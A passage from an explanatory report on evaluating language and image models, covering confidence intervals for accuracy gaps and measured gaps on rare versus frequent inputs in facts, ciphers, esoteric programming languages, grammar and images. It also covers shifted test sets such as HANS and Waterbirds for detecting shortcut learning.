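SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

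Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions. The standard error is 7.75 points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from 4.8 to 35.2 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 40 rare questions.

This formula is unreliable for small groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of a single model with 100 questions each. The usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Newcombe's method is a better choice for a difference. It starts with a Wilson interval for each group, which *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, also uses for its error bars:

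(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. In the example, the Wilson interval is 81.2% to 88.2% for the frequent questions and 49.5% to 77.9% for the rare ones. *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in SAS*, a guide to statistical software, shows how to combine the lower limits, l₁ and l₂, with the upper limits, u₁ and u₂:

Lower limit = (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

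Upper limit = (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

The result is 6.6 to 35.8 points. The next table keeps the accuracies the same and changes the number of questions.

| Frequent questions correct | Rare questions correct | Gap | 95% interval (Newcombe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 of 400 | 13 of 20 | 20 points | 2.7 to 41.9 |
| 340 of 400 | 26 of 40 | 20 points | 6.6 to 35.8 |
| 3,400 of 4,000 | 26 of 40 | 20 points | 7.1 to 35.5 |
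| 340 of 400 | 65 of 100 | 20 points | 10.6 to 30.2 |
| 340 of 400 | 260 of 400 | 20 points | 14.1 to 25.7 |

Asking ten times as many rare questions shrinks the interval by more than half, while the same increase in frequent questions hardly narrows it. With only 20 rare questions, two more correct answers on them would halve the gap to 10 points, with an interval from −4.3 to 32.1. Because that interval includes zero, the evaluator could no longer rule out that there was no gap.

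The two methods differ most when the model gets every question in a group right or every question wrong. If the model had failed every one of 10 rare questions, the gap would be 85 points. The usual formula assigns no uncertainty to the 0% and gives an interval of 81.5 to 88.5 points, while Newcombe's method gives 57.0 to 88.2.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for small samples, partly because they found that standard software libraries lacked Newcombe's method. However, *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* lists several packages that include it. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* applied Newcombe's method to the difference in accuracy between subjects with many images and subjects that were mostly text. The study ran every question three times but counted each once in the sample size, because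 repeated runs don't add new questions.

All these intervals assume the questions are independent. Questions about the same passage, number or town tend to succeed or fail together, so they contain less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error of one reading test about three times as large. In the multiplication test, each end of the ranking had 500 questions but only ten different first numbers. If the results for questions with the same first number had a correlation of 0.2, those 500 questions would give about as much information as 46 independent ones. Adding questions with new first numbers would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than adding questions with the same ten.

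### Matching frequent and rare items

A confidence interval accounts for chance but not for other differences between the groups. Small and round numbers are common in text and also easy to multiply, so part of the multiplication gap may come from difficulty rather than frequency. Comparing numbers of similar size reduces this problem. GPT-J-6B was over 20 points more accurate on multiplications with 24 than on those with 23, which is less frequent. However, 24 may still be easier to multiply because it has many factors.

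Matching applies the same idea to a whole test. For each rare item, the evaluator looks for a frequent item with the same number of tokens and similar length and difficulty, and drops items that have no good match. The evaluator can instead calculate the gap within each group of similar items. The table shows this for the 440 towns, grouped by how many tokens the model needs for each town's name.

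| Town's name | Frequent towns correct | Rare towns correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two tokens | 270 of 300 (90%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 10 points |
| Three or more tokens | 70 of 100 (70%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 points |
| All towns | 340 of 400 (85%) | 26 of 40 (65%) | 20 points |

Half of the original gap came from the rare towns' longer names. If the frequent towns had the same mix of name lengths as the rare ones, the model would get 75% of them right, and the gap would be 10 points. The usual formula, adapted to these groups, gives an interval of about −6 to 26 points for this gap, so 40 rare questions are too few to establish that any gap remains.

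Removing the effect of token count is not always right. Tokenizers usually give common words a single token and split rare ones into pieces. Rarity can therefore make an input longer in tokens, and matching on token count then removes part of the effect that the evaluator wanted to measure. It makes sense to report both the unmatched gap, which shows the total loss on rare inputs, and the matched gap, which shows how much remains when token count is equal.

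Difficulty is harder to match than length. The evaluator needs a measure that doesn't depend on the model's own accuracy, because matching on accuracy may remove the gap the evaluator is trying to measure. Scores from other language models have a similar problem, because the same inputs were probably rare in those models' training data. For arithmetic, the evaluator can count the carries in each problem. In a generated test such as *CogniLoad*, the evaluator can set the length and difficulty of each puzzle separately.

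Kandpal and colleagues used human accuracy to check whether factual questions with few relevant training documents are simply harder. People did best on these questions, the opposite of the language models' pattern. This is evidence that the questions are not simply harder, but people could read the relevant text, while the models had to answer from memory. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against the explanation that rare questions require harder reading than against the explanation that their answers are harder to remember.

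## How large are the gaps that have been measured?

Measured frequency gaps range from less than one percentage point to more than 40. The size depends mainly on the task, but also on how far apart the frequent and rare groups are and on whether the model can reason or search before it answers.

### Facts from memory

In the best-known early study, Kandpal and colleagues tested the open model BLOOM-176B on trivia questions. It answered 25% correctly when about 10 training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. These document counts are a rough measure of relevant training data. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information.

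The researchers also tested whether the relevant documents caused the difference. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, then trained a second one without any of the documents relevant to 100 questions from each frequency bin. This removed about 30% of the data. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the two models differed little, because the first had rarely known the answers either. Since both models faced the same questions, question difficulty can't explain the loss. The second model also had less training data overall, but this made it only slightly worse in general.

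PopQA, another early test, has about 14,000 questions generated from the Wikidata database and sorted by Wikipedia page views. Models also answered more accurately on this test when the questions were about popular entities, as Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) note in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*.

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Results from newer models suggest that this was too pessimistic, although the questions and the measure of rarity differed. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models without search on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, to separate facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall.

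To test storage, the researchers gave the model the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and asked it to complete the statement or answer a question about it. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded in more than half of its gradable attempts at either task. To test recall, they removed the text and asked four questions, two in each direction. For example, one question might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse question would ask which band first played at that club. The model had to answer each of the four correctly more than half the time. The table compares facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with those from the least viewed fifth. "Thinking" means the model generates intermediate reasoning before answering.

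| Gemini-3-Pro | Popular pages | Rare pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that the model both stored and directly recalled about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones, a gap of 24 points. If it had stored rare facts as often as popular ones, the gap would still have been about 21 points, so the difference in recall accounts for most of the gap. In smaller models, such as Gemma3-4B, the storage gap was much larger.

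Requiring four correct answers makes these gaps look larger than they would for single questions. Also, even the facts that people rarely look up come from Wikipedia pages, which developers probably included in the training data. Facts that appear only in an obscure document could show a much larger storage gap.

Gaps are harder to measure in longer answers. Braslavski and colleagues asked three models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and cars, some well known, like the Yangtze, and others obscure, like the River Yare. A program split each answer into 25 to 30 statements and checked whether Wikipedia supported each one. Even frontier models made up facts about some of these entities. Part of any gap between popular and rare entities in such a test may come from the checking, because a true statement about an obscure river can count as unsupported if its Wikipedia page is short.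 The researchers reduced this problem by leaving out very short pages and collecting other pages that link to the rare entities.

With open-ended answers, the choice of measure can reverse the gap. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted entities into three groups by how many statements Wikidata holds about them and sampled 200 from each. GPT-5.4's recall, the share of the reference facts that it produced, was 34% for the least popular group and 47.2% for the most popular, a gap of 13.2 points. Its precision, the share of its statements that were correct, fell from 69% to 62.2%, a gap of −6.8 points. This would make sense if the model made fewer statements about obscure entities but selected them more carefully. DeepSeek V3.2 did better on popular entities by both measures. Llama 4 Scout's recall was about 9% for all three groups, too low to leave much room for a gap.

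Many published scores cover only rare facts, so they measure a model's accuracy on those facts but not the gap between rare and frequent ones. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested models on long-tail questions, such as how many goals a particular footballer scored in the Premier League. Gemini-3-Pro-preview answered 89.7% correctly in a single trial, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 73.7% and Phi-4-reasoning-plus 27.6%. Scores can be much lower in specialised fields. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases, even though the prompt described the patient's symptoms and signs.

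Rare entities can also make reasoning harder. *CommonWhy* (2026) tests whether models can explain events involving particular people, places or things. Its questions about frequent and rare entities use the same set of commonsense rules, so both need the same kind of reasoning, but models did worse on the rare entities.

### Facts with search

A model with web search can answer questions about facts it has not stored. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes rare entities in its search test because models often don't store enough about them. There appears to be no published comparison of a frontier model on the same frequent and rare facts with search on and off. The existing evidence comes from smaller models and specialised systems.

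*Think Before You Link* (2026) measured the effect of search on entity linking, in which a model must identify the entity that a name in a captioned image refers to. Searching Wikipedia improved the accuracy of a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters by 3.8% on the whole dataset and by 18.8% on the entities with the least structured data. Reasoning without search made no significant difference for rare entities, unlike in the study by Calderon and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks and models, but one possible reason is that reasoning helps a model find what it has stored, and a small model has stored less about rare entities.

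Search can fail on rare entities too. In *Think Before You Link*, 72% of the remaining errors occurred because the search missed the right page. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports a similar weakness in dense retrievers, programs that turn text into lists of numbers and look for passages with similar numbers. They work best on entities common in their training data. On simple questions about entities, they do much worse than BM25, an older method that matches words. Kandpal and colleagues found that search made accuracy depend less on the number of relevant training documents but did not remove the dependence.

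### Ciphers and other symbol tasks

In some tasks, a fixed rule determines the answer, so a model doesn't need any facts about the world. In a shift cipher, for example, every letter moves the same number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy", and anyone who knows the shift can decode a strange sentence as reliably as an ordinary one.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that language models would nevertheless do better on likely text, because their training consists mostly of predicting the next word. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and looked for three effects:

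- Sensitivity to task frequency: accuracy is higher on a common version of a task than on a rare version that is equally complex.
- Sensitivity to output probability: accuracy is higher when the correct answer is likely text, such as an ordinary sentence.
- Sensitivity to input probability: accuracy is higher when the text in the question is likely.

The table gives one or two examples of each from GPT-4. Pig Latin is a word game in which players rearrange the letters of each word and add an ending.

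| Effect | Task | Common or likely | Rare or unlikely | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task frequency | Translating into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% | 19 points |
| Output probability | Decoding a shift cipher | 51% | 13% | 38 points |
| Output probability | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% | 44 points |
| Input probability | Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% | 10 points |

Input probability generally had less influence than output probability. The low accuracy on encoding makes the two hard to compare here.

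The shift cipher also shows the effect of task frequency. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13, but with a shift of 12 it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent and begins with the same letter, so a user who couldn't check the decoding might well believe it.

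A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, one of the first models that OpenAI trained specifically to reason (*When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning, Does It Still Show Embers of Autoregression?*, 2024). On the shift cipher, o1-preview scored 92% for the most probable outputs and 47% for the least probable. It was far more accurate than GPT-4, but its gap of 45 points was no smaller. Its error rate rose by a larger factor, from 8% to 53%, compared with 49% to 87% for GPT-4.

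Task frequency affected o1-preview less. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks, but accuracy was sometimes so high that a gap could hardly appear. When it formed acronyms, for example, it scored 100% using the first letter of each word and 99.9% using the second. The researchers therefore made two tasks harder. For sorting, they used words that all began with "i", so that the model had to compare later letters, and it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. For ciphers, they used less probable answers, and it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

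OpenAI hid the text of o1-preview's reasoning but reported how many tokens it used. The model used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than on the common ones, even though its accuracy was nearly the same on both. An evaluator who looks only at accuracy can therefore miss a difference in difficulty.

No one appears to have published the same tests on newer reasoning models. The nearest result is from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), which tested DeepSeek-R1 on a shift cipher using text that was not English. The model decoded the text, but its output included repeated doubts about the answer because the decoded text made no sense in English. When asked to encode a similar text with a shift of 3, it got all five attempts wrong, mostly by swapping neighbouring letters. These attempts are too few to estimate accuracy, but the doubts suggest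 that a reasoning model may still favour likely text.

### Rare programming languages

Large gaps also appear in programming, where the rules are exact. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models the same 80 problems in common languages and in five esoteric ones, which people invented mainly as puzzles or jokes. GitHub, a code-sharing site, has 684,596 projects labelled Python, but only 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare, two of the esoteric languages. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in the esoteric languages, even with the language's documentation and up to five attempts with feedback.

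The gap of about 89 points reflects difficulty as well as rarity, because these languages are difficult by design. Brainfuck has only eight commands, so even simple programs become long and fragile. A follow-up by Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, helps to separate the two factors. It tested agents based on six models in four of the languages. The agents could edit files, run their code and submit up to three solutions to each problem. Brainfuck is by far the most common of the four languages on GitHub, yet five of the six agents had their lowest or joint-lowest score on it. Three agents solved every problem in Whitespace, which has only 125 GitHub projects. Among these languages, difficulty seems to matter more than rarity.

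With these tools, GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting solved 99.7% of the problems on average. In Brainfuck it solved 79 of 80, often by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. When Sharma and colleagues required it to write Brainfuck directly, it solved only 29. The model overcame its unfamiliarity with Brainfuck largely by working in Python, which it knew well, but weaker agents did not manage this. The six agents' scores ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%, although they were within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of ordinary software problems.

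### Grammar

The gaps measured in grammar are much smaller. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) adapts BLiMP, a test made of minimal pairs. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence that differ as little as possible, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". BLiMP covers 67 sentence patterns, mostly with common words. For each pattern, White and Arase generated 1,000 new pairs at each of three frequency levels, or 201,000 pairs in total.

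Only the nouns, verbs and adjectives were changed. These words had Zipf frequency values of 3.5 to 5.5 at the high level, 2.4 to 3.2 at the low level and 1.2 to 2.2 at the very low level. A word with a value of 2 occurs about once in ten million words. The values come from a general list of word frequencies, not from the models' own training data.

The main test compares the probabilities that a model gives to the two sentences. For a sentence s with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the log probability is:

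LP(s) = Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The model is correct if the grammatical sentence has the higher value. A rare word makes both sentences less likely, so its effect can cancel out. Suppose a model gives values of −40 and −43 to a pair with common words, and −52 and −55 to a similar pair with rare words. Both sentences with rare words have much lower values, but the grammatical sentence leads by 3 in each pair.

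This is roughly what happened. Between the most and least frequent words, log probability per word fell by 2.58 on average. If these are natural logarithms, each word became about 13 times less likely. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points:

| Model | High frequency | Low frequency | Very low frequency | Gap between high and very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 78.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% | 1.9 points |
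| Gemma-4-31B | 78.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% | 2.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.7% | 75.1% | 73.9% | 1.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% | 1.4 points |
| Mistral-7B | 78.5% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 0.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.1% | 78.2% | 77.5% | 0.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.3% | 76.9% | 75.7% | 1.6 points |

Larger models did not consistently have smaller gaps. The gaps also varied widely between the 67 patterns. To find these differences, White and Arase used a second test, in which they asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "yes". The next table shows the average for six of the models on some of the patterns that changed most.

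| Pattern | What the model needs to know | High frequency | Change at very low frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Himself" or "herself" in a subordinate clause | The gender of a noun | 90.5% | −17.9 points |
| Passive | Whether the verb takes an object | 91.4% | −15.1 points |
| Missing object | Whether the verb can do without its object | 87.0% | −14.4 points |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | Which noun is the subject, and whether it is singular or plural | 82.3% | +5.0 points |

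The losses were greatest where the answer depends on knowing a particular word. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical, but "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because "readjust" takes an object and "flounce" normally doesn't. The verbs have the same ending and position in the sentence, so a model must have learned how each is used. In another example, it must know that a bhikkhuni, a Buddhist nun, is female. By contrast, anyone who knows the usual plural ending can tell that "these reformist" is wrong without having seen "reformist" before.

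This also helps explain why accuracy sometimes improved. Many common words have several uses. "Bags", for example, can be a plural noun or a verb. White and Arase suggest that rare words provide fewer misleading clues of this kind, so models rely more on word endings.

The losses partly reflect ambiguous sentences. Three native English speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 patterns. On patterns where the models had declined, the speakers chose the intended sentence 97.7% of the time at high frequency and 87.7% at very low frequency, excluding pairs they could not decide. The share of undecided pairs rose from 15.6% to 32.5%, often because the speakers didn't know a word. The models' accuracy on these patterns fell by 6.7 points, but by only 4.2 points when White and Arase kept just the pairs on which at least two of the three speakers had chosen the intended sentence. Ambiguity therefore explains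 over a third of the loss on these pairs.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. On the missing-object pattern, accuracy fell by 14.4 points in the yes-or-no test but by only 1.6 points when White and Arase compared sentence probabilities. Accuracy on common words was already about 20 points lower in the second test, so it had less room to fall.

Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, found a similar contrast between types of task. They measured how much the words in a test overlapped with the pretraining data. More overlap mostly went with better performance on tasks that need functional knowledge, such as reasoning or drawing on facts about the world. Rewording test items without changing their meaning hurt performance on these tasks and, to a lesser extent, on tasks that test formal knowledge such as grammar. A change in meaning therefore doesn't explain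 the drop, but rewording can make a sentence less natural as well as less familiar.

### Images

The plain network tested on ImageNet-LT, the long-tailed set of photographs, was 40.5 points more accurate on many-shot classes than on few-shot ones. There is a gap of similar size in how accurately systems answer questions about particular people, places and things in images. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested SKIP, which looks up information to answer such questions, and an earlier system, RA-CM3. The paper grouped the questions by how often people view the entity's Wikipedia page.

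| Monthly page views | SKIP | RA-CM3 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 74.3% | 71.1% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 65.8% | 63.4% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 54.2% | 52.7% |
| Fewer than 100 | 41.2% | 40.3% |

SKIP lost between 8.5 and 13 points with each step down the table, where each step is roughly a tenfold drop in page views. This is close to a log-linear relation, in which accuracy changes by the same number of points whenever frequency changes by the same factor. If this relation holds, adding a fixed number of examples helps rare entities much more than common ones, but each further gain of the same size needs ten times as much data as the last. However, page views do not measure how many images of an entity the model saw in training.

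Measuring rarity by page views can also understate the gap. In *Think Before You Link*, accuracy dropped more for entities with little structured data and few Wikipedia language editions than an analysis by page views would suggest.

### Which tasks have large gaps?

These results cover different ranges of frequency, so the raw gaps are hard to compare. Dividing each gap by the number of tenfold steps between the frequent and rare groups makes some of them comparable. In FreqBLiMP, for example, the median word frequency fell from 4.05 to 1.85 on the Zipf scale, or 2.2 tenfold steps.

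| Task | Difference in frequency | Gap | Points lost per tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image questions, SKIP | About three steps in page views | 33.1 points | 11 |
| Trivia questions, BLOOM-176B | Three steps in relevant documents | Over 30 points | 10 |
| Passive sentences, six models | 2.2 steps in word frequency | 14.1 points | 6 |
| All grammar patterns, seven models | 2.2 steps in word frequency | 1.5 points | 0.7 |

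The last column is approximate because a step in page views need not equal a step in training documents or word frequency. The two grammar rows use sentence probabilities. A model that guesses would get half of the grammar pairs right but almost none of the trivia questions, which makes the grammar gap look smaller. But allowing for this does not change the order, since the models lost about 5% of their advantage over guessing on grammar as a whole, while BLOOM-176B lost more than half of its accuracy on trivia.

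In these four rows, the gap is large when a task requires information about a particular person, thing or word, and small when a general rule is enough. Ciphers are an exception, because their rule is completely general, yet o1-preview scored 45 points lower when the answer was unlikely text. Arithmetic is another, with a gap of 77.6 points for GPT-J-6B on multiplication. So a task with a simple, general rule can still show a large gap if the model does not apply the rule reliably.

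## What do shifted test sets add?

A frequency gap shows that a model does worse on rare inputs, but not which rule it followed on them. A shifted test set can help identify that rule if it includes inputs on which two candidate rules give different answers.

### Building a test that separates two rules

An evaluator can build such a test in four steps:

1. Name the suspected shortcut precisely enough to work out its answer to any input.
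2. Find or write inputs on which the shortcut and the intended rule disagree.
3. Add similar inputs on which they agree, to check that the model can handle this kind of input at all.
4. Keep everything else the same, such as vocabulary, length and difficulty.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) used this approach to build HANS, a test of natural language inference, in which a model reads one sentence and decides whether a second must then be true. Models usually learned this task from MNLI, a set of about 393,000 sentence pairs. The researchers suspected that models answered "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence appeared in the first. Under that rule, a model would correctly infer "The actor paid the judge" from "The judge was paid by the actor", but would also wrongly infer it from "The actor was paid by the judge". MNLI contained 2,158 examples that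 supported the rule and only 261 that contradicted it.

HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule. In one, the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, as when a model infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". In the other, the second sentence is a complete clause from the first, as when a model infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and the suspected rule gives the right answer on half of them. The table shows the results for BERT, an early language model that scored 84% on MNLI's own test set.

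| Suspected rule: answer "yes" if the second sentence is | Accuracy where the rule is right | Accuracy where the rule is wrong | Conflict gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made of words from the first | 95% | 16% | 79 points |
| An unbroken run of words from the first | 99% | 4% | 95 points |
| A complete clause of the first | 98% | 16% | 82 points |

A model that guessed on these yes-or-no questions would get about half the answers right in both columns. BERT's 4% accuracy in one column means that it was consistently following a wrong rule. Its average over all of HANS was about 55%, which on its own would look like guessing.

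McCoy and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar verbs or difficulty could explain BERT's failure. They used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in every grammatical pattern the test needed, so BERT had been trained on those uses. Crowdworkers were less accurate on HANS (76%) than on MNLI (92%), but they did about equally well where the rule was right (75%) and where it was wrong (77%). Difficulty therefore can't explain why BERT failed only where the rule was wrong.

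BERT was capable of learning a better rule. After the researchers added 30,000 similar examples to its training data, it scored 100% in all six categories. In one repeat of the experiment, they left out six of the 30 kinds of example, including passive sentences where the right answer is "yes". BERT then got 0% of those passive sentences right. It had probably learned a new shortcut, answering "no" to passive sentences, because all the passive sentences still in the added data had that answer.

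### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The best-known shifted test for images is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Bird type and background define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

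The researchers reported worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

Worst-group accuracy = min over g of Acc(g)

They compared ordinary training with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. They trained models with each method for 300 passes through the data and for a single pass.

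| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 300 passes | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, one pass | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, 300 passes | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, one pass | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The models' average accuracies differ by about 4 points and their worst-group accuracies by 79. The model with the lowest average has the best worst-group accuracy. After 300 passes, the ordinary model classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it misclassified 40% of new images in its worst group. It had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that covered similar new images.

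A test set with the training proportions would contain about 12 waterbirds on land per 1,000 images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore put half of each bird type on land and half on water in the test set, then weighted the groups by their training shares to calculate the average. They also balanced the validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that real validation sets often contain the same correlation as the training data and very few exceptions. This makes it hard to choose the version that relies least on the shortcut.

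Small groups also bias the lowest group accuracy downward. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups, and the test has 100 images per group. By chance, the lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 76%. An evaluator should therefore report every group's accuracy and sample size along with the minimum.

### A new mix, a reversal or new inputs

Evaluators use "distribution shift" for several changes that test different things. The simplest is a change in the mix of groups, where the same kinds of input appear in new proportions. Let p be the share of shortcut-consistent inputs. If the model's accuracy on consistent and on conflicting inputs stays the same, then:

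Shift gap = (p_train − p_test) × conflict gap

For the earlier bird model, this gives a shift gap of (0.9 − 0.5) × 68 = 27.2 points when half of the test photographs conflict. A small shift gap may therefore mean only that the mix barely changed. Worst-group accuracy doesn't have this problem, because accuracy on any mix is a weighted average of the group accuracies and so can't be lower than the worst of them.

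A reversed correlation is an extreme change of mix in which the cue that used to indicate the right answer now usually indicates the wrong one. It gives clearer results than making the cue uninformative, because a model that follows the cue drops below chance. With an uninformative cue, that model would only drop towards chance, as would a model that could not do the task.

The third kind of shift introduces new kinds of input, such as drawings of birds or species missing from the training data. The formula no longer applies, because accuracy within each group may change too. A model may fail because its shortcut no longer works, because the inputs are harder, or because it lacks some knowledge.

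A test set can have the same named groups and still contain new inputs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a version of Waterbirds with a different mix of species in the smallest group, and makes similar changes to two other datasets. One training method, PDE, had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original data, but its score fell by about 34.7% when the mix in the smallest group changed. Worst-group accuracy sets a lower limit on accuracy only while the mix of inputs within each group stays the same.

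| Shift | Example | Accuracy of the earlier bird model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% of backgrounds match the bird | 91.2% |
| New mix | 50% match | 64.0% |
| Reversed correlation | 10% match | 36.8% |
| New inputs | Drawings of birds | Unknown without a test |

### Reversing a planted shortcut

With natural data, an evaluator can rarely be sure that only one correlation has changed. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, solved this by planting shortcuts in text themselves. They used three tasks: judging whether a book review was helpful, sorting news by topic and telling thrillers from romances by their plots. They created the correlation in three ways:

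- Label-generated: they inserted a word that depended on the right answer.
- Confounding: a hidden factor influenced both the answer and the inserted word.
- Selection bias: they removed texts until a feature and the answer went together in those that remained.

They then compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which requires training data from at least two sources, or environments. It minimises:

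Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·f)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here f is the model's output, Rₑ(f) is its average loss in environment e, and w scales the output, making the model more or less confident. The second term is a penalty, whose size λ controls. It is large if a change in confidence would reduce the loss in one environment. If a planted word agrees with the answer 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, the right level of confidence in that word differs between them, so a model that relies on it is penalized.

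The final test reversed the correlation. The table shows three of the nine combinations of task and shortcut, including those with the smallest and largest changes.

| Task and type of shortcut | In-distribution: ordinary training | In-distribution: IRM | Reversed: ordinary training | Reversed: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genre, label-generated | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| News topic, confounding | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
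| Film genre, confounding | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |

Across the nine combinations, IRM scored between 2.2 and 11.7 points lower than ordinary training in-distribution, and between 6.9 and 58.1 points higher when the shortcut was reversed. An evaluator with only the in-distribution test would have preferred ordinary training every time, because the planted cue does help as long as the correlation lasts.

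The researchers trained only the last layer of a small language model, so the figures may not hold for larger models trained in full. They also note that earlier benchmarks found no consistent advantage for IRM on naturally occurring shifts. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that a reversed test is useful than that IRM is a general remedy.

How much a model relies on a shortcut also depends on how hard the intended task is. In another experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues used short biographies in which gender correlated with profession during training, then reversed the correlation in the test. With ordinary training, accuracy averaged 28.3% for the five most similar pairs of professions, such as attorney and paralegal, and 58.4% for the five least similar, such as rapper and nurse. The model seemed to rely more on gender when the text offered weaker evidence about the profession.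 The same model may therefore have a much smaller conflict gap on an easier task.

A third experiment shows how a shifted test set can hide a shortcut when it mixes different kinds of input. The researchers added actors' names to film reviews, mostly pairing Morgan Freeman with positive reviews and Adam Sandler with negative ones. The test set had three versions of each review: one with no added name, one with the matching actor and one with the other actor. With ordinary training, accuracy was 87.0% with the matching name and 57.4% with the misleading one. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so accuracy on the whole test set was 73.9%, close to the in-distribution figure of 75.5%.

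### Counting the shortcut's answers

Low accuracy on a shifted test doesn't show what the model did instead of solving the problem correctly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, where they trained small six-layer models to evaluate nested expressions in arithmetic modulo 10. An ordinary chain-of-thought model had access to all of its earlier working, while a recursive model had access only to the subproblem it was solving. Both were almost perfect on problems of familiar length. When the working was 2 to 2.5 times as long as the training limit, the chain-of-thought model scored 10.6% and the recursive model 98.6%.

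These long problems were new inputs, so the chain-of-thought model might have relied on a shortcut or might simply have been unable to handle the length. To find out, the researchers planted a signal in the working that agreed with the answer throughout training, then broke the link in the test. For example, a value from an early step always equalled the final answer, so the model could copy it. They measured the shortcut rate:

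Shortcut rate = test inputs on which the model gives the shortcut's answer / all test inputs

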